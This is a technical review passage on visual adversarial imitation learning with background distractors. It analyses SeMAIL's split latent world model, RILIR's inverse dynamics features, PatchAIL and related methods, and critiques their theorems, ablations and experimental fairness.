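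Adversarial imitation needs a constant supply of fresh practice, and imagined practice is easy to generate with a world model. With ten demonstrations per task, V-MAIL came close to expert performance on four visual tasks, including a car-racing game that took about 200,000 steps of real practice. It made some progress on a fifth task, rotating two balls in a robot hand. A variant that used the world model only as an encoder, without imagined practice, was 30 per cent less efficient.

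None of these tests added distractors. If a video played behind the walker, V-MAIL's latent state would have to contain the video to reconstruct the image, and the discriminator receives that same latent state. Rafailov and colleagues warn that training on image prediction might make the method vulnerable to adversarial visual perturbations.

The video also takes up some of the model's capacity. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) used the true reward to train Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method with the same kind of world model, at three model sizes on the Control Suite's running cheetah. Against a plain background, size barely affected the scores. Against a complex background, scores were much lower and rose with each increase in size, although the task was the same.

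### Two latent states for one image

SeMAIL divides the latent state into a task-relevant part $z^+$ and an irrelevant part $z^-$. Wan and colleagues call their assumption about the two parts action-conditioned transition:

$$p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})=p(z_t^+\mid z_{t-1}^+,a_{t-1})\;p(z_t^-\mid z_{t-1}^-).$$

SeMAIL assumes that the task-relevant and irrelevant parts of the state each depend on their own past but not on each other, and that the agent's last action affects only the relevant part. This treats whatever the agent controls as relevant, which is not true of every task.

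Each part has its own encoder and transition model, and only those for $z^+$ receive actions. Each also has a decoder that outputs an image and a mask. A convolutional layer merges the two masks into one, with a value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel $i$. If the task decoder gives that pixel the value $u_i$ and the background decoder gives it $v_i$, the rebuilt image has the value

$$m_i\,u_i+(1-m_i)\,v_i.$$

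Where the mask is 0.9, for instance on the walker's leg, nine tenths of the pixel value comes from the task decoder.

No labels mark which pixels belong to the walker, so the split depends on the penalty each part incurs for storing information it could not predict. Suppose the best prediction of a joint angle from the previous pose has a standard deviation of 0.2, and knowing the action reduces it to 0.05. The penalty for storing the angle precisely is then about $\log(0.2/0.05)=1.39$ higher per frame in $z^-$ than in $z^+$, so training favours $z^+$. A video frame incurs the same penalty in either part because knowing the action doesn't help predict it, so the assumption does not push the video out of $z^+$.

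Wan and colleagues deal with the video by adding a third decoder $\tilde q$, which has to rebuild the entire image from $z^-$ alone. The reconstruction objective, which training maximises, becomes

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\log q(o_t\mid z_t^+,z_t^-)+\lambda\log\tilde q(o_t\mid z_t^-)\bigr].$$

Once $z^-$ contains the video, storing it in $z^+$ as well has no benefit and would still be penalized. But this background-only loss also encourages $z^-$ to store the body. The loss relies on the task-relevant part of the image being small, and its weight $\lambda$ needs tuning for each task, from 0.25 for the running walker to 2 for the cheetah and the hopper.

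The paired models, the masks and the background-only loss come from TIA, a method by Fu and colleagues. TIA uses the true reward to separate the parts, requiring that one can predict it and the other cannot. An imitating agent has no true reward, so Wan and colleagues used a discriminator's reward instead. The running walker then scored 50.4, compared with 29.0 for random behaviour. They attribute this result to a poor reward producing a poor separation, which in turn makes the reward worse.

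A deterministic expert always takes the same action in the same pose, so its next pose can be predicted without knowing the action. This makes it harder to use the expert's actions to separate what the agent controls from the rest of the image. Varied actions have to come from the agent's own practice, where SeMAIL adds random noise to them.

The world model still needs the demonstrations in its training data. Without them, the score for walking fell from 900.1 to 62.8. Wan and colleagues argue that expert data fit the independence assumption best because an optimal expert ignores distractors. The reason may be simpler. An agent still learning to walk is rarely upright, so an encoder trained only on its images would handle the expert's images badly.

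Imitation then proceeds as in V-MAIL, but uses only $z^+$. The policy takes $z^+$ as input, the transition model for $z^+$ predicts 15 steps ahead (10 in the racing game), and the discriminator compares pairs of $z^+$ and action.

### When expert and agent share the same videos

The first experiment used five Control Suite tasks with grey driving videos in the background, and the racing game with its ordinary images. The expert's and the agent's backgrounds came from the same videos, so a given pose produced the same distribution of images for both. The experiment therefore tested imitation with distractors, but not with a visual mismatch between the expert and the agent.

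Each method received ten demonstrations per task. DA-DAC is Discriminator-Actor-Critic with image augmentation, and DisentanGAIL is the method that limits how much its features reveal about the environment. The final scores are averages over four training runs:

| Method | Walker, walk | Walker, run | Cheetah, run | Finger, spin | Hopper, hop | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 965 | 540 | 630 | 332 | 263 | 936 |
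| V-MAIL | 315 | 155 | 75 | 3 | 0 | 538 |
| DA-DAC | 25 | 28 | 33 | 0 | 0 | −58 |
| DisentanGAIL | 61 | 69 | 37 | 133 | 1 | −62 |
| SeMAIL, both models receive actions | 125 | 100 | 72 | 31 | 66 | 24 |
| SeMAIL, no background-only loss | 94 | 338 | 73 | 23 | 19 | 943 |
| SeMAIL | 900 | 463 | 218 | 161 | 91 | 901 |

SeMAIL beat V-MAIL on every task. Wan and colleagues call its performance near-expert, which fits both walker tasks and the racing game, where it reached 86 to 96 per cent of the expert's score. On the other three tasks it reached 34 to 49 per cent, and its scores varied widely between runs.

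The expert was weak on some tasks. Wan and colleagues trained their Control Suite experts with TIA on images that contained the videos, so that the expert's actions would depend only on what an agent could see. Their expert scored 332 at spinning an object with a simulated finger, while the expert in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023), which has no such videos, scored 932 on the same task.

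SeMAIL's two special features, the background model without actions and the background-only loss, both mattered in the Control Suite. When the background model also received actions, the two parts swapped contents, and the image rebuilt from $z^+$ contained no task information. This is expected, because when both models receive actions, either can store the body equally efficiently, and the background-only loss then favours $z^-$. Removing that loss left pieces of the added video in $z^+$. In the racing game the loss brought no benefit, as there was no added video and the relevant part fills much of the image.

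A systematic difference in backgrounds can't explain V-MAIL's failure here. Its world model may have used too much capacity on the background videos to represent the body well. Its discriminator may also have memorised the particular stretches of video in the ten demonstrations, as the discriminators in the TRAIL experiments memorised block layouts. In the racing game, V-MAIL did well early on and then got worse. Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to a discriminator that had learned to use irrelevant parts of the image.

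### When the agent's videos are new

For the second experiment, Wan and colleagues trained the expert and recorded its demonstrations with the first eight driving videos, then trained the agent with the last eight. Now the same pose did produce different images for the two. The scores below run from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the expert:

| Method | Walker, run | Cheetah, run | Finger, spin |
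|---|---|---|---|
| V-MAIL | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| DA-DAC | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| DisentanGAIL | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.47 |
| SeMAIL, both models receive actions | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| SeMAIL, no background-only loss | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| SeMAIL | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

SeMAIL did much better than V-MAIL on all three tasks, with its smallest lead on the walker. However, these are the highest returns each method reached, while the first table gives final returns. That probably explains why SeMAIL's cheetah reached 0.86 here but finished at only about a third of the expert's score in the easier experiment. Reporting the maximum favours methods that do well briefly and then deteriorate, and in practice nobody could identify the best point in training without the true reward.

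The 1.47 for DisentanGAIL is less impressive than it looks. In these tasks its discriminator judged images, but its policy received the physical state as a list of numbers, so the background videos could not affect the policy's input. The expert had to act from images. If that expert again scored about 332, 1.47 corresponds to roughly 487, about half of what the expert without background videos achieved. DisentanGAIL's reward must still have been useful across the two sets of videos on this task. Wan and colleagues suggest that the finger's actions change the image very little, which suits a method that limits information about the environment.

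The running walker result is also surprising, because SeMAIL scored 0.84 without the background-only loss and 0.38 with it. Wan and colleagues suggest that without the loss, the task model may have kept more information about the image, which could help with different backgrounds. But extra information about the background should also help the discriminator identify the agent. The loss may instead have drawn part of the walker's body into $z^-$. Neither explanation is fully convincing, because the same loss raised the walker's score from 338 to 463 when the videos were shared. The stated errors, 0.01 and 0.04, are too small to explain the reversal.

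Wan and colleagues also looked at the discriminator's output for imagined cheetah trajectories. The estimated probability that the behaviour came from the expert was close to 0 with V-MAIL and close to 0.5 with SeMAIL. Images decoded from V-MAIL's latent states still showed the background, while those from SeMAIL's showed mainly the cheetah's body.

A probability near 0.5 could also mean that $z^+$ has lost the information needed to tell good running from bad, but SeMAIL's score of 0.86 on this task makes that unlikely. A probability near 0 does not by itself rule out learning. When $D$ is small, V-MAIL's reward $\log D$ is almost the same as the log-odds reward, and with an ideal discriminator the log-odds reward keeps its full gap between good and bad poses. V-MAIL's discriminator was probably not ideal and had come to rely on the background.

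The experiment does not test clean demonstrations. Both sets of videos show grey driving scenes, so the background model can apply much of what it learns from one set to the other. Pairing a plain wall with a video would create a larger difference. Li and colleagues later ran SeMAIL as a baseline with white noise and masks in the learning environment.

SeMAIL's training objective also does little to stop $z^+$ from recording which environment an image comes from. That fact doesn't change during an episode, so the transition model can predict it perfectly after the first frame. The penalty for storing it is at most $\log 2=0.69$ for a whole training sequence of 50 frames, half the penalty per frame for the joint angle in the earlier example. SeMAIL relies on the task decoder not needing the information. *Invariant Adversarial Imitation Learning From Visual Inputs* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues,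 2023) instead keeps a single world model and restricts the mutual information directly, to make the model's latent states insensitive to changes of environment.

### What the theorem covers

Wan and colleagues justify imitating within $z^+$ with a chain of inequalities:

$$D_f\bigl(\rho_\pi(o,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(o,a)\bigr)\le D_f\bigl(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)\bigr)\le D_f\bigl(\rho_\pi(z^+,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(z^+,a)\bigr).$$

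Here $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the agent's and the expert's occupancies, and $D_f$ can be any of a family of divergences that includes Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon. According to the theorem, an agent that matches the expert in $z^+$ also matches it in underlying states and in images.

The first inequality comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who prove it by data processing: if two distributions pass through the same random process, the results can't be easier to tell apart than the originals. Here, the process is the observation function, which turns states into images. If the expert and the agent have different observation functions $U_E$ and $U_\pi$, the ratio in the proof becomes

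$$\frac{\rho_\pi(s,o,a)}{\rho_E(s,o,a)}=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}\cdot\frac{U_\pi(o\mid s)}{U_E(o\mid s)}.$$

The last factor cancels only if the two functions are the same. Suppose the agent behaves exactly like the expert, but in front of videos that the expert never saw. The divergence between states is then zero, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence between images is at its maximum, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The inequality fails in this case because it would require 0.69 to be at most 0.

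The theorem can cover the first experiment, but it doesn't cover the second even if the state $s$ includes the current video frame. The same observation function then applies to the expert and the agent, and the first inequality holds. But the expert and the agent never visit the same state, so the middle term is $\log 2$ for every policy. The second inequality therefore fails when the agent matches the expert in $z^+$. Its proof assumes that $z^-$ has the same distribution given $z^+$ for the expert and the agent, which is false when their videos don't overlap.

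A narrower argument does carry over to the second experiment. The agent doesn't need to match the expert's images, only the part of the state that affects the task, $s^+$. If a given value of $z^+$ implies the same distribution of $s^+$ in both environments, data processing gives

$$D_f\bigl(\rho_\pi(s^+,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s^+,a)\bigr)\le D_f\bigl(\rho_\pi(z^+,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(z^+,a)\bigr).$$

This holds even with different backgrounds. But it assumes that the encoder gives $z^+$ the same meaning whatever video plays in the background, which the training objective doesn't guarantee.

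Imagined practice adds another source of error. Wan and colleagues adapt a bound from V-MAIL on the difference in return between expert and agent, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error of the transition model, $R_{\max}$ the highest reward per step, and $D_{TV}$ the total variation distance, with the agent's occupancy measured inside the model:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)+\frac{\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

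SeMAIL uses $\gamma=0.99$, so a model error of 1 per cent makes the second term $100\,R_{\max}$, the highest discounted return possible. The bound explains why model errors matter, but it is too loose to predict how well an agent will do.

### Look-alike distractors and the cost of rebuilding images

Using actions to separate the agent from a distractor is harder when the two look alike. In *AD3*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) placed a recording of a second cheetah or walker behind the one the agent controlled. They trained with the true reward and without a background-only loss. When the background model received no actions, as in SeMAIL, nearly everything stayed in the task-relevant part, including the second figure. Giving the background model the agent's own actions made the task-relevant and background parts swap, as in Wan and colleagues' ablation. Giving it the second figure's actions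 separated the two almost perfectly.

Those actions are normally unknown, so AD3 infers a substitute from the changes that the agent's own actions can't explain. On the running walker with a look-alike, it scored 435, compared with 330 for Dreamer and 264 for TIA. Wang and colleagues argue that SeMAIL's background-only loss, which might push a second figure out of $z^+$, doesn't suit this setting. When two figures take up about the same area, the relevant part is no longer small, and the loss can push the wrong figure into the background.

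SeMAIL also has to learn to reconstruct distractors that its policy will never use. Learning a world model takes considerable computation even without distractor videos. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* compares V-MAIL with LAIL, which also imitates in a latent space but learns no world model. At catching a ball in a cup, both finished close to the expert's score, but V-MAIL took about three times as much wall-clock time to reach 75 per cent of it. SeMAIL adds a second world model and a third decoder, and its experiments took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

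Reconstruction is still used. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) trains a single world model with an image decoder and a discriminator on its latent states, the same combination that made V-MAIL vulnerable to background distractors.

The alternatives avoid reconstructing pixels. VIBES, the method of Freed and colleagues, trains latent states to predict only rewards and the next latent state. On robot manipulation tasks with real indoor scenes as backgrounds, its results did not differ significantly from those of a recent Dreamer model with more than three times as many learned parameters. However, VIBES needs the true reward, and its theory doesn't guarantee that distractors disappear, since a latent state that keeps everything also predicts rewards well. Removing them depends on the latent state's limited capacity.

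*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) keeps SeMAIL's division into controllable and uncontrollable parts but predicts latent states instead of images. It strengthens the division with two further losses, which train the model so that the action can be inferred from successive controllable states but not from successive uncontrollable ones. The agent plans towards a goal image, so it needs neither a reward nor a discriminator.

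CF-JEPA reached the goal in 48 per cent of trials on a two-jointed arm task when two coloured rectangles moved along the edges of the image. A model without the division managed 7 per cent, and one that learned to reveal actions but also lacked the division managed 10 per cent. Without distractors, CF-JEPA did worse than the simplest model, succeeding in 61 per cent of trials compared with 86 per cent. Byrd and colleagues tested only this kind of distractor, in simulation. Like SeMAIL, their method assumes that the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable one, which would be wrong for a robot working beside a person.

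## Inverse dynamics representations: the RILIR experiments

Action prediction can also supply the features for a similarity reward, as in Li and colleagues' RILIR (robust visual imitation learning with inverse dynamics representations). In their experiments, the demonstrations are clean, but the agent practises with visual noise, masks or changing backgrounds. RILIR compares expert and agent using an encoder that has learned to infer actions from successive images. Unlike SeMAIL, it doesn't reconstruct images, so it doesn't have to model the distractors.

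### Features that recover the action

The encoder $\phi$ turns each observation into a short vector. An inverse dynamics model $g$ takes the vectors of two successive observations and predicts the action between them. Both networks train together on the expert's recordings and the agent's own practice. For continuous actions, a standard loss is the squared error:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb E\,\bigl\lVert g\bigl(\phi(o_t),\phi(o_{t+1})\bigr)-a_t\bigr\rVert^2.$$

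For the walker, $g$ outputs six numbers, one for each motor command. Recovering them requires information about how the joints moved, but not about the wall behind the walker.

Bayes' rule shows when this argument holds exactly. Let $s$ and $s'$ be successive physical states, and $c$ and $c'$ the distractors that appear with them. If the distractor changes independently of the body and the action, then

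$$P(a\mid s,s',c,c')=\frac{\pi(a\mid s,c)\,T(s'\mid s,a)\,P(c'\mid c)}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s,c)\,T(s'\mid s,b)\,P(c'\mid c)}.$$

The factor $P(c'\mid c)$ cancels, so the distractor can affect the prediction only through the policy $\pi(a\mid s,c)$, which may depend on it. If only one action could have led from $s$ to $s'$, the policy makes no difference either, and the best possible predictor does not depend on the distractor.

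White noise also favors an encoder that pools pixels. If each pixel on the leg carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 400 of them reduces it to 0.005, which makes the action easier to predict. Nothing favored pooling in the random encoder from the earlier calculation.

The objective also lets the expert's and the agent's embeddings differ as much as their poses do, which avoids the conflict that limits gradient reversal. RILIR therefore needs no recordings of failure or random behaviour from the expert environment.

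However, the loss doesn't penalise an embedding for containing the background. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for every clean image and 1 for every noisy one, and $g$ gives it no weight. That number then doesn't affect the prediction error, so its gradient is zero and the loss will never remove it, although an encoder of limited size may happen to drop it. A discriminator that receives the embedding could recognise every agent frame from that number alone.

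Keeping background information can even lower the loss when several actions have the same effect. If the walker's leg is already pressed against its stop, commands of 0.8 and 1.0 leave it in the same place. Suppose the expert uses 0.8 nine times out of ten in this position, while the agent uses the two commands equally often. The best prediction is 0.82 for the expert and 0.90 for the agent. With equal amounts of data from each, a predictor that can't distinguish them does best by predicting 0.86, and its mean squared error rises from 0.0068 to 0.0084. Background information would remove that extra error by letting the predictor tell the expert from the agent.

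The same ambiguity separates learning with recorded actions from learning without them, as *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* proves. If expert and agent share the same physics, the chain rule gives

$$D_{KL}\bigl(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)\bigr)=D_{KL}\bigl(\rho_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(s,s')\bigr)+D_{KL}\bigl(\rho_\pi(a\mid s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(a\mid s,s')\bigr).$$

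The last term, the inverse dynamics disagreement, compares the actions the agent and the expert take to produce the same change of state. It is zero when only one action can produce that change. An agent that learns only from the expert's successive states can measure the first term on the right but not this one.

RILIR needs the expert's actions both to train its encoder on the clean images and to behaviour-clone its starting policy, so ordinary video can't serve as a demonstration. *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2023) introduces MAAD, which instead uses an inverse dynamics model to infer plausible actions from the expert's successive states and pulls the agent's policy towards them. Under visual mismatch, the inferred actions would be less reliable, because a model trained only on the agent's noisy images would have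 to infer actions from clean ones.

### What the critic loss adds, and what it can bring back

Training a representation to predict actions doesn't preserve everything that matters about the body. In Cartpole Swingup, one of RILIR's test tasks, a cart moves along a rail to swing up a hinged pole and keep it upright. The force that explains a given change in motion depends on the pole's angle and the current speeds, but not on the cart's position, at least away from the ends of the rail. However, the task's true reward is highest when the cart is near the centre.

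RILIR also trains the encoder with the loss of the critic, the network that predicts future reward. In its standard form, this loss compares the critic's estimate with the current reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

$$L_Q=\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(Q(\phi(o_t),a_t)-r_t-\gamma\,\bar Q(\phi(o_{t+1}),a_{t+1})\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly changing copy of the critic. If the expert keeps the cart near the centre, a good similarity reward will be higher there, and the encoder will have a reason to retain the cart's position.

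But the agent has no true reward, so $r_t$ is a similarity reward that depends on the encoder. Suppose the reward is 0.2 lower in front of bright video frames, and a bright passage lasts 20 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, that passage lowers the discounted return by about 3.6. The critic can predict this drop only if the embedding contains information about the background, so the critic's loss pushes the encoder to represent the background, which can then affect later rewards. A similar feedback loop ruined TIA's separation when Wan and colleagues gave it a discriminator's reward instead of the true one. White noise is less of a problem, because the noise in one frame doesn't help predict the noise in the next.

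RILIR calculates rewards with a target encoder, a copy that slowly follows the trained encoder. Like ROT's periodically updated copy, it keeps the reward from shifting with every training step. The encoder and the reward still affect each other, but more slowly.

### Combining a frame reward with a trajectory reward

From the target encoder's embeddings, RILIR computes two similarity rewards. One matches the agent's whole trajectory to the expert's by optimal transport, as ROT does. The other comes from a discriminator that judges each step separately. The agent receives their weighted sum:

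$$r_t=r_t^{\text{traj}}+\beta\,r_t^{\text{disc}}.$$

If the embedding still contains a constant mark of the learning environment, such as the 0 or 1 described above, the mark affects the trajectory reward and the discriminator differently. With squared distance, it adds exactly 1 to every entry of the cost matrix, which lowers every trajectory reward equally and leaves the matching unchanged. The discriminator, however, can use the mark to identify all the agent's frames. Under GAIL's reward formula, the discriminator's reward then shrinks towards zero for good and bad poses alike, leaving the agent with only the trajectory reward.

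The two rewards also have very different scales. In a 1,000-frame episode, the coupling gives each frame a weight of one thousandth. A cost difference of 0.5 between a good and a bad pose therefore changes the transport reward by only 0.0005, while GAIL's reward can change by 0.6. Unless the transport reward is scaled up, $\beta$ has to be around a thousandth for the two rewards to have similar influence.

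Li and colleagues write the discriminator reward as $-\log D$. This is the usual GAIL reward if $D$ is the probability that the data came from the agent, which is how Ho and Ermon labelled the classes. If $D$ is the probability that the data came from the expert, the formula gives higher rewards to frames that look less like the expert's. The experiments probably rewarded frames that look more like the expert's, since the agents learned more slowly without this reward. Anyone reimplementing RILIR should check that the labels in the discriminator's loss agree with the reward.

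### PatchAIL: scoring the image in pieces

PatchAIL, one of the baselines in these experiments, uses a discriminator that scores patches of the image separately. An ordinary discriminator gives the whole image one score, so a small local change can make the entire image look unlike the expert's. For an 84 × 84 image, PatchAIL's discriminator outputs a 39 × 39 grid of scores, each based on a window of 22 × 22 pixels. Neighbouring windows overlap heavily. Training applies the classification loss to every score separately, and the reward is usually the average of the scores.

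Some versions also compare the pattern of scores across the grid with the expert's average pattern. They turn the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two into a similarity $\exp(-D_{KL})$, which either multiplies the reward or adds to it. In the multiplicative versions, a divergence of 1 cuts the reward to 37 per cent of its original value.

PatchAIL works well on clean images but is computationally heavy. On 13 Control Suite tasks without distractors, it performed about as well as LAIfO, a method from *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* that compares compact latent states instead of pixels, but LAIfO needed significantly less computation. *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* (2024) finds that PatchAIL takes nearly twice the training time and GPU memory of GAIL on Cartpole Swingup.

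Patches should help against a distractor that stays in one place. A black square of 10 × 10 pixels overlaps about 240 of the 1,521 windows, or 16 per cent, and doesn't change the scores of the rest. Patches help much less if the black pixels are scattered. If 1 per cent of all pixels go black at random, a window of 484 pixels has no black pixels with probability $0.99^{484}$, or about 0.8 per cent, so almost every window contains evidence that the image came from the agent. White noise affects every window. Many windows also show only background, which gives the discriminator plenty of evidence about the environment but none about the pose.

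### Cartpole and walker under three kinds of perturbation

Li and colleagues first tested RILIR on Cartpole Swingup and Walker Stand. The demonstrations came from environments without visual noise. The agents practised either in clean environments or in environments with one of three perturbations: white noise, random masks, or changing backgrounds from the easy setting of the Distracting Control Suite. Each learning curve shows the return averaged over ten evaluation episodes and three training runs.

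The baselines were behaviour cloning, SeMAIL, PatchAIL, two versions of ROT (one with image augmentation), and Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), which Kostrikov and colleagues designed to work on many problems without task-specific adjustments.

| Method | Source of reward | Starts from a cloned policy | Result with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | It is the cloned policy | Worse than RILIR |
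| DAC | Discriminator | No | Worse than RILIR |
| ROT | Optimal transport | Yes | Worse than RILIR |
| ROT with augmentation | Optimal transport | Yes | Better than plain ROT in some cases only |
| PatchAIL | Discriminator on patches | Yes | Severe drop from its clean performance |
| SeMAIL | Discriminator on separated features | No | Similar to other baselines on Walker Stand with backgrounds; slower under easier perturbations |
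| RILIR | Optimal transport and discriminator | Yes | Near the expert with noise and masks; best of the methods with backgrounds |

In the clean environments, all the methods performed nearly the same, so the large differences elsewhere must come mainly from the perturbations, not from a general advantage of RILIR. The near-tie also depends on well-implemented baselines. *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* reports that plain GAIL struggled even on Cartpole Swingup without distractors.

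PatchAIL performed about as well as DAC in the clean environments, but its performance dropped sharply in the noisy ones. Li and colleagues conclude that averaging over patches hardly helps an agent cope with a visual shift. The window counts predict this for scattered masks and white noise, but averaging could work better against a single fixed obstruction.

With white noise and masks, RILIR came close to expert performance and needed far fewer samples than the baselines. Masks may be fairly easy to handle if they change from frame to frame. Observations in these tasks commonly stack three frames. If a new random mask covers a tenth of each frame, the chance that a given pixel is hidden in all three is one in a thousand, so the encoder can often recover the missing part from the other frames.

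Changing backgrounds were by far the hardest perturbation. RILIR still learned and did better than the baselines, but it didn't come as close to the expert. Li and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. Pooling pixels doesn't average out a video, and encoding a scene that lasts for many steps may help the critic. Moving objects in the video also produce differences between successive frames that the inverse dynamics model has to distinguish from leg movement.

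### Masks on four tasks, and what happened without each part

The next experiment used random masks on two Meta-World tasks and two further Control Suite tasks. RILIR again learned faster and reached higher final performance than the baselines, and the masks again impaired PatchAIL. Li and colleagues report that RILIR came within 5 per cent of the expert, measured by return or by success rate.

This is a strong result for masks, but the success rate at any point in training comes from only 30 episodes, ten from each of three runs. One failure lowers the rate by 3.3 percentage points, so a difference between, say, 97 and 93 per cent amounts to one episode and would mean little unless it persisted over several evaluations.

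Li and colleagues then used two environments with random masks, Drawer Close and Hammer (in which a robot arm drives in a nail), to test RILIR with parts removed. They regard Hammer as the easier task because RILIR took nearly a million steps to converge on Drawer Close.

Removing the inverse dynamics objective mainly lowered the agent's final performance, while removing the discriminator reward mainly slowed learning. Both effects were larger on Drawer Close, and the complete method varied least between runs.

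RILIR without the discriminator reward is close to ROT with different features. This version achieved most of full RILIR's performance with trajectory matching alone, so the features seem to matter more than the discriminator reward.

The two ablations don't show whether the improved features helped mainly through the reward or through the policy. The policy also acts on the encoder's output, so better features can help it choose the right action despite the masks, even if the reward stays the same. An experiment could separate these effects by calculating the reward from clean renderings of the agent's states while still giving the policy masked images. If removing the inverse dynamics objective then hurt performance as much as before, that would mean the objective helps mainly through the policy.

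Masks are also an easier test than a persistent background video, so the comparison on Hammer and Drawer Close provides little evidence about whether inverse dynamics prevents such a video from affecting the reward.

### Reading the saliency maps

To examine what the encoder had learned, Li and colleagues drew saliency maps. The saliency of a pixel is the total size of the changes in the embedding when that pixel changes slightly:

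$$\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial\phi_i(o_t)}{\partial o_t}\right|.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the $i$-th number in the embedding. After 200,000 training steps on Finger Spin, where a simulated finger turns an object under random masks, the saliency map was high on the finger but not on the masks. After 600,000 steps on Walker Stand with a changing background, the map showed that the encoder still picked out the positions of the walker's legs.

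The maps agree with the theory, but they measure only the effect of very small changes, and a mask is a large change. Suppose a unit in the network outputs $\max(0,x-0.5)$ for a pixel of brightness $x$. A mask that changes the pixel from 0.8 to 0 lowers the output from 0.3 to 0. The slope at $x=0$ is zero, so the masked pixel has zero saliency even though the mask changed the embedding. A map can therefore make an encoder look less sensitive to masks than it is.

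Attention maps also distinguish poorly between stronger and weaker imitators. In *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation*, the maps of both methods compared focused on the agent's joints, although one method imitated better.

A more direct test would render the same pose with and without the distractor and measure how far the embedding moves. If it moves by 0.1 while two clearly different poses are 2.0 apart, the distractor can barely affect a distance-based reward. If it moves by 1.5, the reward is unreliable even if the saliency map looks sensible. A discriminator could still use a shift of only 0.1 to tell the agent's frames from the clean demonstrations if the shift were always in the same direction.

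*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses saliency during training instead of afterwards. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, tracks the important objects in the demonstrations to produce saliency maps, which guide a cloned policy's attention towards those objects and away from distractors. In a driving simulator and on a real robot, the method outperformed ordinary behaviour cloning and methods that used recorded human gaze. Such maps could in principle also guide a reward encoder's attention, including to objects the robot doesn't control, but *AutoFocus-IL* tests only cloned policies.

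### How fair the comparison is

RILIR, ROT and PatchAIL have a head start because they begin with a cloned policy, while DAC and SeMAIL learn the task from scratch. RILIR's lead over ROT is therefore better evidence for its features than its lead over DAC or SeMAIL. Starting DAC and SeMAIL from the same cloned policy would have made a cleaner test of the rewards.

The comparison with SeMAIL also depends on the training budget. Li and colleagues attribute SeMAIL's slow progress to optimising a forward model, and they also ran it for additional steps. A learning curve that stops while a method is still improving shows how fast the method learns, not its final performance. Speed may matter most for a robot that wears out with use, but final performance is more informative about which representation removes distractors.

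SeMAIL was also trained on clean demonstrations, although Wan and colleagues developed it for demonstrations with moving backgrounds. Its background model therefore had little to learn from in the expert data. The RILIR experiments are a fair test of SeMAIL under clean-to-noisy mismatch, but not of its general ability to handle distractors. They also used the same weight for its background-only loss on every task, which could understate what the method can do.

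The augmentation baseline leaves out the most obvious remedy, which is to add the same white noise or masks to the expert's images before training the discriminator. It instead uses the image augmentation of DrQ, a reinforcement learning method that shifts images by a few pixels, which doesn't imitate static, missing pixels or a new background. Li and colleagues suggest that augmentation sometimes failed because it added computation and couldn't cover every kind of visual change. Adding the distractors to the expert's images would make a more demanding baseline. If the added noise had the right distribution, noise would no longer identify the agent, and the distractor evidence $\lambda$ would return to 1.

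Unlike RILIR, that remedy requires knowing the distractor in advance. But RILIR works best against white noise and masks, which are easy to generate. Backgrounds are harder to anticipate, so a method that needs no list of distractors would be most useful for them, yet RILIR's results on backgrounds are weaker. Li and colleagues point out that the two approaches can be combined, because training with the inverse dynamics loss can also use augmented images.

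Three runs leave considerable uncertainty about the size of each difference. If the scores of three runs have a standard deviation of 100 points, a 95 per cent t-interval for their mean extends about 248 points in either direction. The ten evaluation episodes make each run's score more precise but don't reduce the variation between runs. If RILIR and a baseline were equally good, all three RILIR runs would still beat all three baseline runs by chance once in 20 comparisons.

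RILIR led under every perturbation on the first two tasks and again on the four masked tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation for its lead. The results are good evidence that RILIR beats these implementations under noise and masks, but they aren't enough to estimate by how much it would beat them with new random seeds.

### Different physics, larger visual changes and cloned policies

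Li and colleagues state that RILIR may fail when the agent's observations differ greatly from the demonstrations, and that the inverse dynamics objective may be unsuitable when the two environments have different dynamics. The results with changing backgrounds already suggest the first limitation.

The second follows from the loss. Suppose the agent's robot is twice as heavy as the expert's, so that the same movement takes a force of 0.6 instead of 0.3. If a model has equal data from both environments but can't distinguish them, its best prediction is 0.45, which is wrong by 0.15 each time. It can remove this error by using the background to identify the environment. Training then encourages the encoder to keep background information, which a discriminator can use to separate agent from expert while ignoring behaviour. For changed dynamics, Li and colleagues point instead to Chae and colleagues'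 RIME, which imitates several experts at once.

Inverse dynamics has done less well in tests outside similarity rewards. *DMC-VB* (2024) is a dataset of Control Suite recordings with visual distractors, built to compare representations. In its tests, pretraining an encoder didn't improve behaviour cloning with any of the methods tried, including inverse dynamics. Cloned policies also did much worse with distractors than without them, and much worse when trained on images than on physical states.

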